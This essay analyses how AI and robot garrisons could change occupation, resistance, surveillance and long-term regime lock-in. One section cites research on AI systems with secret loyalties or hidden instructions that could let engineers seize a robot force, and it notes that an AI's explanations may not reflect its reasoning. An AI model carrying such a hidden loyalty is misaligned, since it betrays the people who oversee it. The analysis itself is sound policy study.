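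The robots would have to do much more than shoot. Patrols also search houses, break up quarrels and decide whether a boy is holding a pipe or a gun barrel. Scharre told Rodriguez that most of the drones in Ukraine were still remotely controlled, and that he expected large groups of cooperating drones to arrive over several decades. Faster progress in AI could bring them sooner. Machines that fought well but dealt poorly with people would have the same weakness as mechanised armies, whose vehicles kept soldiers away from the villagers who knew the insurgents. A robot garrison would therefore need surveillance good enough to make up for that lost contact.

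A rich enough ruler could defeat resisters even if its patrol robots cost far more than the attacks that destroy them. Suppose the ruler has 100,000 robots worth $20,000 each, and resisters destroy 1,000 a week with $500 devices that succeed one time in four. The ruler loses $20 million a week and the resisters spend $2 million. But the ruler's yearly loss is only about $1 billion, roughly a hundredth of what the United States spent per year at the peak of its war in Afghanistan.

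In the bargaining model, a side that loses little by fighting has less reason to offer moderate terms. By making occupation cheaper, robots might therefore make harsh settlements more common as well as easier to enforce.

### Ruling without local workers

Conquered people have often had power over their conquerors because the conquerors needed their work. German strikers in the Ruhr frustrated the French occupation of 1923, and British rule in India became much harder once many Indians refused to cooperate. A ruler with automated mines, farms and factories could ignore a strike. *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* makes this argument about governments in general, predicting that control of automated infrastructure may come to matter more than taxes on workers.

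One reader replied that no number of robots could secure a mine against a truly hostile population unless the ruler was prepared to kill or displace the people around it. This reader argued that a ruler always needs some legitimacy, because insurgents can block access to whatever the ruler wants. Another reader thought the dispute depended on whether the ruler was willing to kill or displace people. The first reader's objection is strongest for pipelines, railways and power lines, which run for hundreds of miles past people's homes. It is weaker for a fenced mine in an empty desert that ships its ore by air or along a short guarded road.

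Full automation would be difficult to achieve, because people would still be needed to maintain the machines. It might also be the most dangerous of the four changes. The Spaniards in Mexico had a selfish reason to keep native people alive, because they wanted their labour. A ruler who needed nothing from a population would have no such reason and would lose less by expelling it. Expulsion ended resistance in Nagorno-Karabakh within days.

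### Generosity and persuasion

The same wealth could make resistance less attractive. If AI made the victor's economy ten times bigger, a tenth of its output could replace the entire former income of a defeated country whose economy had been as large as the victor's before that growth. Few insurgents could offer their supporters as much. But this arrangement would have a severe commitment problem, because the ruler could stop the payments at any time and a people without weapons or useful labour could not enforce the promise.

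Money may also do little about the most important grievances, if Darden is right that people's sense of nationhood matters more than how an occupier treats them. Aid could still win over people with no strong feelings either way, which might be enough to deprive insurgents of shelter.

Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) found in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* that chatbots shifted political opinions in experiments with nearly 77,000 people in Britain, mostly by supplying many factual claims. The methods that made the chatbots more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. The participants had volunteered to talk to a chatbot and had no particular reason to distrust it. People under occupation would have a reason, because they would know that the occupier ran theirs.

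A ruler might prevent more resistance by combining information with rewards. Beraja and colleagues describe a third stage of autocracy, after rule by fear and rule by propaganda, in which the state predicts each person's behaviour and adjusts rewards and punishments to match. Such a system could give a family a flat or take away a travel permit without sending soldiers. It would reduce resistance by giving each person more to lose by resisting, whatever they thought of the government.

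### AI in the hands of resisters

Resisters would have AI too. A group could download a small model and run it on its own computer to plan an attack, write malicious software or design a drone. Scharre thinks cheap autonomous weapons help small groups more than large ones. He points to the boats packed with explosives that Ukraine used against the Russian Black Sea fleet. The boats cost a few tens of millions of dollars in total and sank or damaged several warships worth hundreds of millions.

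Ukraine, however, is a state with factories, an army and rich allies. A resistance cell in an occupied city would have to get motors, batteries and explosives past a ruler who watches every shop and parcel. AI helps the ruler most in finding people, because the ruler has far more data and computing power. It helps resisters more when they only need to break something, because they can choose the time and place.

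Automation would also give a defeated population more targets to sabotage. *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* predicts that mass protests will become easy to ignore, but that individual hackers and saboteurs will still be able to disrupt large systems. A robot garrison needs electricity and communications, whereas human soldiers can keep guarding a bridge after the power fails. One flaw in the robots' software might also affect every unit at once.

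Outside help could matter more than anything the resisters make themselves, as it often did for earlier rebels. Another power could supply an AI-equipped resistance with parts, stolen plans or access to its own best models. A state that dominated only one region would probably face this, since its rivals would have good reason to prolong the resistance. Global dominance would prevent such outside help until another state caught up.

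### Whom the ruler has to trust

A ruler who replaces soldiers with machines depends more heavily on fewer people. When part of the army in India rebelled in 1857, the British still had loyal regiments in Madras and Bombay. But if every robot runs the same model, a hidden fault or a secret instruction could turn the whole force against the ruler at once.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) warn in *AI-Enabled Coups* that AI could let a small group seize power without the support of soldiers and officials. One danger they describe is an AI system with a secret loyalty to whoever trained it. The engineers who maintain a ruler's AI garrison could take it over in this way. The defeated population might gain from the confusion or just get a new ruler. The original ruler could divide control among several teams and models, but the teams would then have to cooperate, and each would gain some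 power to refuse.

The ruler also has to trust the machines' output. Scharre told Rodriguez about VRYAN, a Soviet system from the 1980s that was supposed to predict an American surprise attack. KGB officers earned credit for sending in reports, so they filled it with worthless ones. Local police in an occupied country would have the same incentive if they earned bonuses for reporting suspects. An AI might notice the pattern, but Scharre adds that an AI's explanation of a conclusion may not reflect how it reached that conclusion.

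### Whether such rule could last forever

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022) that AGI would make it technically possible to preserve a detailed set of goals and to build institutions that would probably pursue them for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. They call this lock-in because it would be extremely hard to reverse.

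Regimes have usually changed because their founders died, successors had other ideas, officials bent the rules, subjects rebelled or rivals attacked. An AI need not age, and a regime could staff its police and ministries with copies of one loyal system. If a new situation made the founders' wishes unclear, the regime could run a stored copy of the original system and ask it. The regime could also store several copies of the AI's goals and correct errors by restoring all of them from the majority version. If each copy had an independent 1 per cent chance of corruption between checks, the chance that a majority was corrupt at any check would be about 1 in 3,400 with three copies and less than 1 in 2 billion with eleven.

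In "The Totalitarian Threat" (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan argued that totalitarian states softened after their founders died, partly because the new leaders could see that freer countries were doing better. He added that a world government would have no freer countries to compare itself with, and that technology might solve the problem of succession.

Finnveden and his co-writers claim that lock-in is feasible, not that it is likely. They assume that people have learned to make AI systems reliably follow the goals they are given, and that no outside power can seriously threaten the regime. Majority voting among AI copies protects against random errors, but not against mistakes in the original goals or flaws that every copy shares. The founders must also agree on what to preserve, and rulers who valued their freedom to change their minds might not want to preserve anything so strictly.

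A regime with a constant 1 per cent chance of collapse each year has about a 37 per cent chance of lasting a century and a 0.004 per cent chance of lasting a thousand years. To have an even chance of lasting a million years, it would need a yearly risk below about 7 in 10 million. No human institution has come near that. Proponents of lock-in argue that human institutions are the wrong comparison. They may be right, but there is no evidence yet of how an AI-run institution would behave over even ten years. Even a regime that lasted only two centuries would be terrible for the people living under it.

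### Quiet without acceptance

East Germany shows why a quiet population can mislead its rulers. By 1989 its secret police, the Stasi, had about 90,000 staff and well over 150,000 informants in a country of some 16 million people. The Stasi knew a great deal about the opposition, but the government still fell within weeks once people saw how many others wanted change. The economist Timur Kuran argued in "Now Out of Never" (1991) that people under such regimes hide their real opinions, so even opponents underestimate how many agree with them.

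On 9 October 1989 about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig, and the police and soldiers waiting there did not shoot. Robots would not hold back for the reasons those men did, although somebody would still have to order them to shoot.

Measured by years without large-scale violence, Xinjiang has had a durable peace for about a decade. Nobody, including the government, can tell whether Uyghurs have accepted the outcome, because they could go to prison for answering honestly. In other occupations, historians could see what happened after the garrison left. A garrison of machines might never leave, so the calm could last for generations without anyone learning whether the population had accepted its rulers.

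Such a ruler would also have less reason to seek acceptance. Britain promised to respect Indian princes and religions in 1858 because it could not risk another rebellion like the one it had just put down. A ruler whose machines could prevent a rebellion would not need to make such a promise.
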